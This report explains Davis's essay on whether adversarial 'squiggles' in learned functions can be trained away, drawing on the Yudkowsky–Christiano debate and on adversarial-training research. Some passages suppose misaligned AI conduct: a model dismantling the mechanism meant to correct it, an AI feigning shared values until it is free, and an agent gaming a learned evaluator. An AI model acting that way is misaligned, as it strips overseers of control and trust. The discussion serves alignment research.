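# Zack M. Davis's "Ironing Out the Squiggles": can adversarial flaws in what AI systems learn be trained away?

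## The post and the disagreement behind it

"Ironing Out the Squiggles" is an essay by Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about artificial intelligence and reasoning. He published it on 29 April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum that has long hosted arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. The forum's index of posts on the subject, *Adversarial Examples (AI)*, lists it under his name. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, wrote a 2022 essay that belongs to the same debate. This report's question is whether more or better training can remove the flaws that specially chosen inputs expose in AI systems, or whether a capable enough search will always find some. The account of Davis's views below is based on his other writing, chiefly a March 2024 post, and not on the text of the essay.

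The word "squiggle" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used it in a 2018 argument with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. A squiggle is a place where a learned function differs from the intended one in a way a search could find.

### Learned functions and adversarial examples

A function assigns an output to every input. For example, a function that reads handwritten digits takes an array of pixel values and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Writing out rules for this is hard, so engineers fit the function to examples instead. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, the March 2024 post, Davis describes neural networks as a technique for fitting curves. The network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values determine which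 function it computes.

The fitting starts from pairs, each consisting of an input x and the label y that people want for it. For the current parameters θ, the computer works out the network's output on x and measures how far it falls from y, which gives an error J(θ, x, y). It then calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

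θ ← θ − λ ∇<sub>θ</sub> J(θ, x, y)

Here λ is the size of the step. Repeated over a large stock of examples, this is gradient descent.

The fitted function reproduces its examples, as expected, but it also usually gives sensible outputs on new inputs, which Davis calls the big empirical surprise of the 2010s. One would expect a formula with more parameters than examples to match the examples and produce nonsense everywhere else. Davis notes that networks with only slightly more parameters than examples do behave that way, but that performance on new inputs improves again in much larger ones.

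"New inputs" here means new inputs from the training distribution, the range of common and rare inputs that the examples come from. Photographs that people take and upload form one such distribution. A new photograph from the same source resembles the old ones in many ways that nobody has to specify. Most possible arrays of pixels are nothing like photographs, and others are photographs altered in ways no camera would produce. Gradient descent lowers the error on the examples it gets, and the function's behavior elsewhere is a by-product.

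An adversarial example exploits that by-product. It is an input altered so that a model misjudges it, although people see nothing wrong with it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They shifted each pixel value up or down by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, choosing the direction that would increase the network's error. The network then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though to a human eye it looked unchanged. Goodfellow and his colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village that is convincing on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution.

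Finding these inputs takes no special ingenuity. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, explained in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that an attacker uses the same procedure as the trainer, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the error. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he said. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise of the same size has essentially no effect in many cases, because its many small pushes cancel out. So an attacker can easily find a flaw that would almost never turn up by accident, and the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano centers on that difference.

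### The 2018 exchange

The two men were arguing about Christiano's plan for building capable AI systems that remain open to human correction. In outline, people first train a modest assistant. A person working with many copies of it can handle harder problems than the person could alone, and gradient descent then trains a new assistant to reproduce what the whole team does. The cycle repeats with the stronger assistant. The two argued in the comments on a list of questions and answers about the plan that Alex Zhu posted on LessWrong on 1 July 2018.

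Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could in principle produce human-level thinking, since natural selection had done so with enough trials. But he objected that Christiano reasoned as if training for some behaviour X produced X. Yudkowsky thought it produced something that mostly conforms to X but departs from it in strange places, like those that adversarial examples reveal in existing networks. Inputs in these places look typical of the training distribution, but the system doesn't label them as people intended. He did not expect that, by the time developers were trying to build general AI, anyone would have a competitive way to learn from labelled examples without leaving squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He said he was cheering Goodfellow on, though, and would recommend giving him a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it. In a sentence that Davis's title echoes,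 Yudkowsky wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power," at least in any amount the physical universe could supply.

Why should this matter for a system that nobody is attacking? Yudkowsky's answer is that a system which optimises hard generates unusual inputs for itself. Suppose that one learned component scores plans and another part of the system searches for the plan with the highest score. The score of a plan x is then

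s(x) = v(x) + e(x)

where v is the plan's real merit and e is the component's error. The search maximises the sum, so it favours plans with high merit and, just as readily, plans with a large error in their favour. Some invented numbers show the effect. If one plan in a billion carries a huge positive error, a tester who checks a thousand plans at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of coming across one. A search through a trillion plans will come across about a thousand of them and put them at the top of the list. A search that follows the gradient, as Carlini's attacker does, may need far fewer trials.

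Yudkowsky adds that any output that achieves a difficult goal is already unusual compared with a random output. Useful plans therefore tend to lie where training examples are scarce and the component's errors are least constrained. He thought some squiggles might grow into what he called daemons, processes inside the system that pursue their own ends, but his argument requires only that the intended behaviour breaks under "a load of optimization".

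He also thought that the repeated cycle in Christiano's plan would not avoid the problem. If gradient descent trains the first assistant, that assistant will have squiggles, so it would not train the second one faithfully. The first assistant would also already have to be very capable, so the danger would arise at the first step.

Christiano began by saying that he did not really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. He agreed that a model may do badly on inputs unlike its training data, but said that one can retrain it on those inputs and repeat until the errors settle down. He answered the objection about weird inputs that the system itself generates by saying that those are exactly the inputs to train on. As the system changes and generates different inputs, one trains it on those too.

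This reply draws on a result from learning theory. "Regret" is the total error a learner accumulates beyond that of the best model in some comparison class. For certain methods, regret over T rounds provably grows no faster than about √T, whatever the inputs, so the average excess error per round shrinks like 1/√T. Christiano thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks behaving in practice as if they obeyed such a bound. But the bound is useful only if the comparison class contains a model that does well, and it limits only the average error. Christiano himself acknowledged later in the thread that a system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until people add corrective data, and that after a catastrophic failure they will generally have no chance to add any.

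Christiano predicted that the smallest network that correctly classifies every perturbed version of natural images is probably bigger, and needs more data, than the smallest one that gets most of them right. Given enough of both, he thought, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to make the model fail) would probably produce a model that resists such perturbations. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Their claims conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano's assumes a large enough network and enough data, while Yudkowsky's denial covers only feasible amounts of computing power and squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. A network that resisted every attack researchers knew how to mount in 2018 could be consistent with both claims.

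Christiano thought the harder problem was errors that allow no second attempt. His example is a model that, when its inputs shift, fails by deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. He defined a catastrophic failure as one from which people could never recover, even if it happened in the laboratory. A low average error rate doesn't protect against such failures. He argued that a model could avoid them by keeping an extremely wide margin around anything irreversibly destructive, even if it was clumsy in every other respect and didn't exactly match what people intended. He named two conditions for this to work. Doing the task while keeping the margin must not be much harder for a model than doing the task alone, and there must be a way to train for the margin, which requires distinguishing models that keep it from models that would fail badly in some rare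 case.

Christiano had several methods in mind for meeting the second condition: adversarial training, mathematical verification of a model's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs, and inspection of its internal workings. The search for bad inputs has to be good enough that any that exist are much more likely to turn up in training than in use. He proposed making the search easier, for instance by letting the searcher set the network's internal activations directly, or by counting any input that leads to suspicious-looking reasoning as a success, even if it falls well short of causing harm. Earlier that year, he told Yudkowsky that a proof that such reliability is impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

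Another participant in the thread doubted that anyone could separate avoiding catastrophe so neatly from the rest of an AI system's work. If people use a system for a task as large as preventing nuclear war, avoiding disaster is part of every step of its reasoning. Breaking the task into many small decisions and taking votes works when a few decisions go wrong independently, but not when a shared flaw in how the model represents the world makes many go wrong together. This seems a serious problem for ambitious uses, but much less of one for a system whose tasks are narrow enough that it can always safely refuse or stop.

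They also disagreed about how to interpret the field's history. Yudkowsky pointed to generative adversarial networks, Goodfellow's 2014 method in which one network produces imitations and a second tries to tell them from real data. He said that in a world where Christiano's plan worked without a long struggle, researchers would have made the method stable within six months of its invention. Christiano answered that, by Goodfellow's account, the method had worked the night he thought of it, and that its later instabilities were the ones theory would suggest. He would be content if making AI safe went about as well. He wanted the work to resemble writing a cryptographic library, which is a lot of trouble at first but then uses the same algorithms with larger security parameters as computers get faster.

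Christiano gave a chance of more than 1/3 that AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is one of the tasks that scale well in this way. By his reading, Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it is not. Christiano could still have thought alignment more likely to fail to scale, and he said he gave significant probability to a future of continual ad hoc repairs. Neither number is an estimate of whether squiggles can go away.

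### Removal and catastrophe

The exchange involves two questions: whether training can remove squiggles, and whether those that remain would be catastrophic. The record up to 2024 favoured Yudkowsky's expectation that removing them would be a long struggle. OpenAI had described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address "in the short term", though with serious effort. In 2024, Carlini judged that more than nine thousand papers in ten years had brought very limited progress on image classifiers. He acknowledged that the field may have set itself too hard a task by assuming an attacker who has full access to the model and can change any pixel. Slow progress also does not refute a prediction about what would happen with enough capacity and data.

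Whether these flaws persist is a separate question from whether they lead to catastrophe, because a flaw can persist and do no harm. Carlini's example is a photograph of a tabby cat that a network labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence, and he remarks that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. A system without squiggles can also be dangerous. In the March 2024 post, Davis imagines a system that learns which actions increase the balance of a bank account and searches for the best of them. It would discover theft and fraud even if the learned function generalised exactly as its designers expected, because they had chosen the wrong function for it to learn.

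So Christiano could concede the first question entirely and still have hope on the second, whereas Yudkowsky needs squiggles to survive and also needs the system's own search to reach one that matters. But the questions are not fully independent, because a model that *never* fails catastrophically must be robust on every input, if only in that respect. Christiano bets that keeping a wide margin is an easy property that a great many models share, which would make it easier for training to find one of them. Yudkowsky's other main objection in the thread was that deference to human correction is unnatural for a mind, and about as hard to instil by examples as a lasting belief that 51 is prime in a system otherwise good at reasoning. If the safe property is like that, few models have it and training is less likely to find one.

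How hard the system searches also matters, because a squiggle does no damage if no search reaches it. In the March post, Davis leaves open the possibility of careful designs that use learned functions to imitate processes people already trust, and that "don't search harder than their representation of value can support". Davis grants that this may be little comfort to anyone who expects such designs to lose out to more powerful systems that do search harder.

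## How adversarial examples arise and what adversarial training changes

In training, the computer calculates the gradient of the error J(θ, x, y) by working backwards from the output through the layers. If it carries on to the input, it also finds how the error changes with each pixel value in x, which is what an attacker needs to know. The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph takes one such step:

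x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> J(θ, x, y))

ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the full ε, even if changing that value alone would have little effect.

A linear model shows how such small changes add up. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model scores the image by multiplying each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. The attacker raises an input by 1/255 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 1/255 where its weight is negative. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.00004, but all the shifts point the same way:

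150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The two perturbations change each pixel by the same amount, yet one is about 388 times as effective as the other. If the usual logistic function turns the score into a probability, raising the score by 5.9 can take the model from 5% confidence in a class to 95%. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same effect in a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25.

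Deep networks are not linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following a network's output along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The output bent significantly more along that line than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the image. The sum above explains how tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks. It also doesn't explain why training would give weight to patterns so faint that people overlook them.

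### Faint patterns and crowded features

One answer is that the faint patterns are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the error.

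To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They used pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. For example, they might choose the label "cat" for a picture of a dog, then alter the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

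A second version of the experiment largely answers the objection that the alterations might have added a trace of visible cat to each picture. It used a fixed rule to set the new labels, so that all dogs, for example, became "cats". A network that learned from what people can see would therefore give wrong answers on the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%. This would be hard to explain if the perturbations were meaningless noise. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way, and they cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful.

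On this account, collecting more ordinary photographs will not remove the flaw, because the faint patterns will still predict the labels. The network has learned something true about the training distribution that people did not intend it to rely on.

Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks instead at how a network stores its features. A layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If only a few features are active at a time, the layer can hold many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs this interference is small and the network can suppress it, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their small effects add up, much as in the linear example.

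*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that adversarial vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks. Gorton and Lewis used a similar model that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the model packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. When they trained it on adversarial inputs, it packed in fewer. Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition there. Sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, did better on adversarially trained versions of the network. Images altered by a multi-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of the vulnerability,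 but they cannot say how much it contributes.

The two accounts are compatible. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network learned about real cats from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations had activated combinations of features that the old network used to recognise cats. In the same kind of toy model, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack in, and that the dropped features were the ones with the most interference. On both accounts, a network becomes robust by losing something that helped it on ordinary images. The accounts differ on whether a larger network would help. It would have more room for features, which could reduce the crowding, but it would be just as likely as a small network to learn a fragile pattern that predicts the label.

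### Training against the worst case

If ordinary data will not discourage these features, the training objective has to. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the error, which the earlier formulas call J, and δ is the perturbation. The inner part asks for the allowed change to an image that does the most damage. The outer part asks for the parameters that make this worst-case error as small as possible, averaged over the training distribution. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. One round of training goes as follows:

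1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate how the error changes with each pixel value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the error.
3. If any value is now more than 8/255 from where it began, bring it back to that limit.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all. This completes the inner attack.
5. Calculate how the error on the altered images, with their correct labels, changes with each parameter, and take one ordinary step of gradient descent. This is the outer update.
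6. Start again with fresh attacks, because the network has changed and the old ones may no longer be the worst.

A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin implies that step 5 lowers the worst-case error if the functions involved are smooth and the attack found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds here, so Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around single images, and the final errors clustered tightly with no outliers. They acknowledge that there could still be isolated, much worse points that this kind of search would miss, and these are the points Yudkowsky worries about.

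The effectiveness of adversarial training depends heavily on the attack used during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on random noise of the same size as their attack, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% with no protection. A larger version trained on the attack itself misclassified 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations are allowed, a network trained on single-step attacks learns to handle only those and has no resistance to attacks that take several steps.

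Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with the full procedure, correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary test images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classified 95.2% of ordinary images. The smallest networks for handwritten digits could learn the ordinary task, but under adversarial training they assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks learned to resist the attack.

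### What people see in the altered images

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether this training brings a network's categories closer to human ones or only moves the flaws elsewhere. They altered photographs to fool four versions of one network, ResNet50, and showed images to 119 people recruited online. One version had standard training, and the others had adversarial training with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine animal categories, with no time limit.

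The budgets here are straight-line distances, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 values. Two typical photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, are about 130 apart. The main results are for perturbations of size 30, or roughly 20/255 per value if spread evenly. Such a change can be visible, but random noise of that size does not stop people recognising the object.

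Perturbations designed against the standard network had hardly any effect on people. With perturbations of size 30 designed against the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of responses no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The researchers also blended each photograph with a real picture of the target animal, up to the same distance, but this did no better than leaving the photograph alone. The brief viewing time was not responsible either, since the disruption was much the same at anything from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

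One can think of a network and a person as each dividing the space of possible images into regions, such as "dog" and "cat". The smallest change that moves an image out of a standard network's "dog" region leaves an image that people still call a dog. With a robust network, the smallest such change often moves the image into the same new region for both the network and the person. The robust network's boundaries are therefore closer to the human ones, at least in these directions.

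The network's answers and people's answers still don't change at the same points. Disrupting people's answers as much as the networks' took a perturbation about twice as large, so there are many images on which the network's answer has changed and people's have not. These are adversarial examples in the usual sense. The experiment also tested only places where the network's answer changes, so it would miss a place where people see a new animal but the network's answer stays the same. Training with a budget of 10 brought the network no closer to people than training with a budget of 3, so raising the budget further may not close the gap.

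The gap is much wider for images unlike photographs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times for 18 CIFAR-10 networks and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Natural images of a class vary in about 10. For a standard network the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so almost any image is close to one the network would confidently classify as a cat. More robust networks had lower figures, but even the best had about 250, and most of the "cats" and "ships" found for these networks still looked like noise. Only a few classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals. Because every search began from noise, the images found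 are probably noisier than the full set a network would confidently assign to a class. But nothing keeps a system that searches for high scores near photographs either.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

A measurement of robustness is only as reliable as the attack used to make it, and many proposed defences have failed against better attacks. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on digits with a budget of 0.7. That cannot be real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial inputs. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that defences can appear to work by hiding the gradient that an attack follows, without removing the flaws. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences, but its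 measured accuracy also falls as attacks improve. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% against a single-step attack and 45.8% against a stronger one.

Researchers now mostly measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models listed there with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.28% under attack, again with a budget of 8/255. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. On ImageNet, with a budget half as large, the robust models average 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. On average, adversarially trained models are less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.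 The listed models date from 2018 to 2024, so the comparison doesn't cover later progress.

How much further can size and data take this? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data. They fitted the results with a curve whose simplest form is

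L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the error that no amount of either removes. The curve guided them to a network with 73.71% accuracy under attack, then a record. It also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. By their estimate, that is 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, and hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed.

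The limit near 90% seems to come partly from the test. Three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, reviewed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. If an altered horse now looks like a dog, a network that calls it a dog has not made a mistake. Combining the raters' average score on all 2,629 images with the network's correct answers on the rest gives about 90%, close to where the curve levels off. Three raters from the same team are weak evidence, and the images were designed to fool the network rather than people, so this figure doesn't measure human robustness. But even with the 727 invalid images removed, the network scores only 79.5% on one of the simplest tasks in the field. It still errs on 1,902 of the 10,000 test images after changes that leave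 the object recognisable.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with coloured masks, corruptions and changes of style. These attacks were not tuned to the model under attack, and they are gentler than a search for the worst case. A tenfold increase in model size cut their success rate by 13.4 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training data cut it by 3.2, though larger models also tended to be trained on more data. Three networks that the study trained on images with geometric masks became resistant to masks of new shapes, but not to masks in new colours.

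This record supports Christiano's prediction that resisting every small perturbation takes a bigger network and more data. The fitted curve also supports, in principle, his view that enough of both would work for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, since it levels off at about the human raters' level. In practice, the methods of 2024 would need far more of both than is feasible, and only better algorithms could change that. The estimate doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky either, because 10<sup>30</sup> operations is wildly impractical but well within physical limits. However, his claim was about any flaw that a powerful intelligence could find, and the 8/255 limit excludes nearly all the places where such an intelligence might look, including the noise that robust networks still confidently label as animals.

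## From recognising images to learning human values

An image classifier and a system that scores plans have the same basic form. Both learn from human examples to give answers that people can recognise but can't define. The classifier turns a picture into a label, and the scoring system turns a description of what would happen into a score for how good it would be. As with images, the worry is that the scores could match people's judgements on nearly every case anyone checks, but still be very high for a few outcomes that people would hate. A planner that searches for the highest score would choose one of those outcomes.

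Whether it does so depends on what sort of error is small. As before, let v(x) be the real merit of an outcome x and s(x) its learned score, but now suppose that the score is never wrong by more than some amount b, on any outcome at all. If x\* is the best outcome and x̂ is the one with the highest score, then

v(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − b ≥ s(x\*) − b ≥ v(x\*) − 2b

The search loses at most 2b, however many outcomes it considers. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because one outcome in a billion with a huge error in its favour hardly changes the average, but a full search will still choose it.

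### Learning what a face looks like

Grace's 2022 essay lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would end in catastrophe. One gap concerns Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile. In his example, a future shaped by something that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might consist of one excellent moment repeated forever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose is plainly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She thought people might leave out boredom when writing down human values from memory, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes different errors, and these looked mostly small to her.

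She also argued that human values span a range, because people's values differ and one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. If an AI's values fell somewhere in that range, the result need not be worse for a given person than a future decided by other people. A case for worry therefore has to show that the gap between an AI's values and human values will be too large, not just that AI will learn human values imperfectly. Grace expected more data to shrink the gap, and she could not think of a slight difference in values that would be a disaster. She made an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share people's values until it is free to act on its own, because its real values could be almost anything.

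Critics agreed that errors would be harmless if they were small everywhere, but they expected errors that are tiny in familiar situations and huge in a few strange ones. A single measure of the distance between two sets of values doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the objection in terms of faces, saying he would be impressed when the image that a system rates as *most* face-like looks human. Another participant in the discussion thought this was confused, because nobody uses image generators that way. A generator turns a list of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, into a picture. Setting every number to zero gives the most typical input, and the generator StyleGAN2-ADA produced a normal face from it.

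The reply was that a planner has a different job. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that ranks highest by their standard of quality, not the most typical one, so that standard has to be reliable even for the highest-ranked essays. The equivalent test for faces is to take a network that scores pictures and search for the picture it scores highest. Both sides of the thread agreed that this search gives poor results on its own. The experiments that started from noise showed that even robust classifiers confidently label a good deal of noise as cats and ships.

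Grace's example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than she wanted. It shows that a network can learn a complicated human concept without dropping an important part, which was far from obvious in 2009, but not that the learned concept can withstand a search for inputs that fool the network. One of her defenders said that she never claimed it could, and doubted that safe AI requires a judge that no adversary can fool.

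### Agents that do not maximise their own evaluations

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that nobody is likely to build a judge that withstands unlimited search, and argued that designers should therefore avoid systems that search against one.

Turner imagines two schoolchildren. One wants his mother to rate his plans highly, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. They act alike at first, but as the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher when they involve him. He eventually finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard with his head at a certain angle, his model of her returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no interest in the scribbles, because making them is not hard work. Turner thinks a judge would fail in the same way even if the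 goal were only to plant flowers or play noughts and crosses, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause.

In Turner's view, real decision-makers are more like the second child. A person choosing between three research projects may undervalue one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to find a plan perfectly designed to deceive them, because they aren't looking for one. An agent that wants diamonds and can predict its own thinking would avoid thoughts likely to trick it into seeing diamonds that aren't there. In Turner's rough sketch, such an agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It takes five suggested changes from a learned generator, adopts the first one it expects to yield more diamonds, and repeats this until no suggestion helps.

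But that loop still works by raising a learned score. Attacks on images also work by small improvements and need only a handful of them, so small steps alone give no protection. Turner's agent is protected because its suggestions come from a model of sensible plans, whereas the attacker's come from the gradient of the score. The agent can also avoid only the mistakes it can foresee. If its concept of a diamond includes some other crystal, it won't recognise a plan to make that crystal as a trick. Turner grants that a very capable agent with the wrong values would be deadly, and one critic added that an agent with imperfect values might compete with people for resources. In Turner's argument, the agent doesn't search for squiggles, but it must still learn roughly the right values.

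### Davis's two dialogues

Davis wrote his version of the debate as fictional conversations between Doomimir, who is almost certain that current methods of aligning AI will fail, and Simplicia, who isn't. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Doomimir repeats Yudkowsky's 2018 objection that whatever function gradient descent finds for a messy task will have "all sorts of weird squiggles", and that these will kill everyone once a powerful system optimises over them.

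In reply, Simplicia cites the finding that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Training can teach a network to ignore such patterns, so this explanation of squiggles is more hopeful than one in which they are an inevitable product of the method. One reader was unconvinced and offered to bet money on a test. It would involve training two networks on the same pictures, then altering a picture so that neither people nor the first network change their answer. The reader expected that the altered picture could still fool the second network. If so, at least some flaws are peculiar to a single network, and predictive patterns in the data would not explain them.

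She also doubts that messy tasks have only arbitrary, brittle solutions. Word2vec and FastText, two programs that represent words as lists of numbers, produce lists that look very different. But describing each word by its similarity to a fixed set of other words gives nearly the same result for both programs, so the language itself seems to determine most of the structure.

Her third piece of evidence concerns mistakes by the people who label the training data. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, so she wonders why biased human ratings should cause a disaster instead of slightly worse performance. She mentions that this works only if the right label is more common than any single wrong one. Twenty random labels spread evenly over ten digits meet that condition, because each wrong digit turns up twice and the right one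 three times. The result is therefore reassuring about careless raters, but it has little bearing on raters who share a bias. If they all preferred the same convincing falsehood, the wrong answer would be the most common, and the network would learn it.

Doomimir considers all this irrelevant. He says that learning complex behaviour on the training distribution was never the hard part, because the search for new behaviour is what makes intelligence both useful and dangerous.

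The argument resumes in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), where Simplicia points out that image classifiers are improving. Pictures altered to fool an adversarially trained network now affect people too, as in the experiment by Gaziv and his colleagues. Classifiers built from image generators rely on shape more than texture, as people do. She asks why this step-by-step progress towards human-like perception doesn't count as progress on alignment.

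Doomimir replies that if a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, the target is one possibility in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Work on robustness might supply a few of those bits. He compares relying on that work to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays with a simple program that imitates the surviving ones. The program would do better than random typing but would still have almost no chance of reproducing the plays.

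The figure of 100 bits is an assumption, and the calculation treats all the possibilities as equally likely. Simplicia had already objected that such counting would also predict that neural networks fail on new inputs, since most functions that fit the training examples do. Nearly all possible programs can't write English, yet training finds ones that can. Counting can't settle whether the training data and the biases of gradient descent favour the right goals, which is what matters here. Simplicia's own answer is that the target may be wider than Doomimir thinks. A plausible reconstruction of a lost play could be valuable even if some lines were wrong.

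In a later review of this dialogue, Davis wrote that he had given Simplicia, the less pessimistic character, a foolish name to show that he was exploring ideas without staking his reputation on them, but that she represents his own views here more than elsewhere in the series. He added that Simplicia does not think anyone is on track to specify values for a superintelligence "at the end of time", and suggested that the real disagreement may be about whether a less ambitious target could save some of the future's value. A comment in Simplicia's voice below *The Standard Analogy* accepts that superintelligent agents will eventually get what they want and destroy much else as a side effect, but says that the long run is "far away". On this view, AI could do a lot of useful work before anyone builds a system whose goals have to be exactly right.

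Another reader complained that Simplicia had missed the main issue, which is whether a powerful AI must be the relentless maximiser that pessimists describe. The complaint is fair, since the squiggle argument relies mostly on the assumption that it must, and evidence from image classifiers can't show whether that is true.

### Responses to the essay

"Ironing Out the Squiggles" has 36 comments on its own page, according to LessWrong's index *Adversarial Training*, but seems to have drawn little comment elsewhere. Stanislav Fort, one of the researchers behind the experiments with noise, published the closest thing to a companion piece, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, four months later. It is not a reply to Davis, but a commenter on it recommended Davis's essay as covering similar ground.

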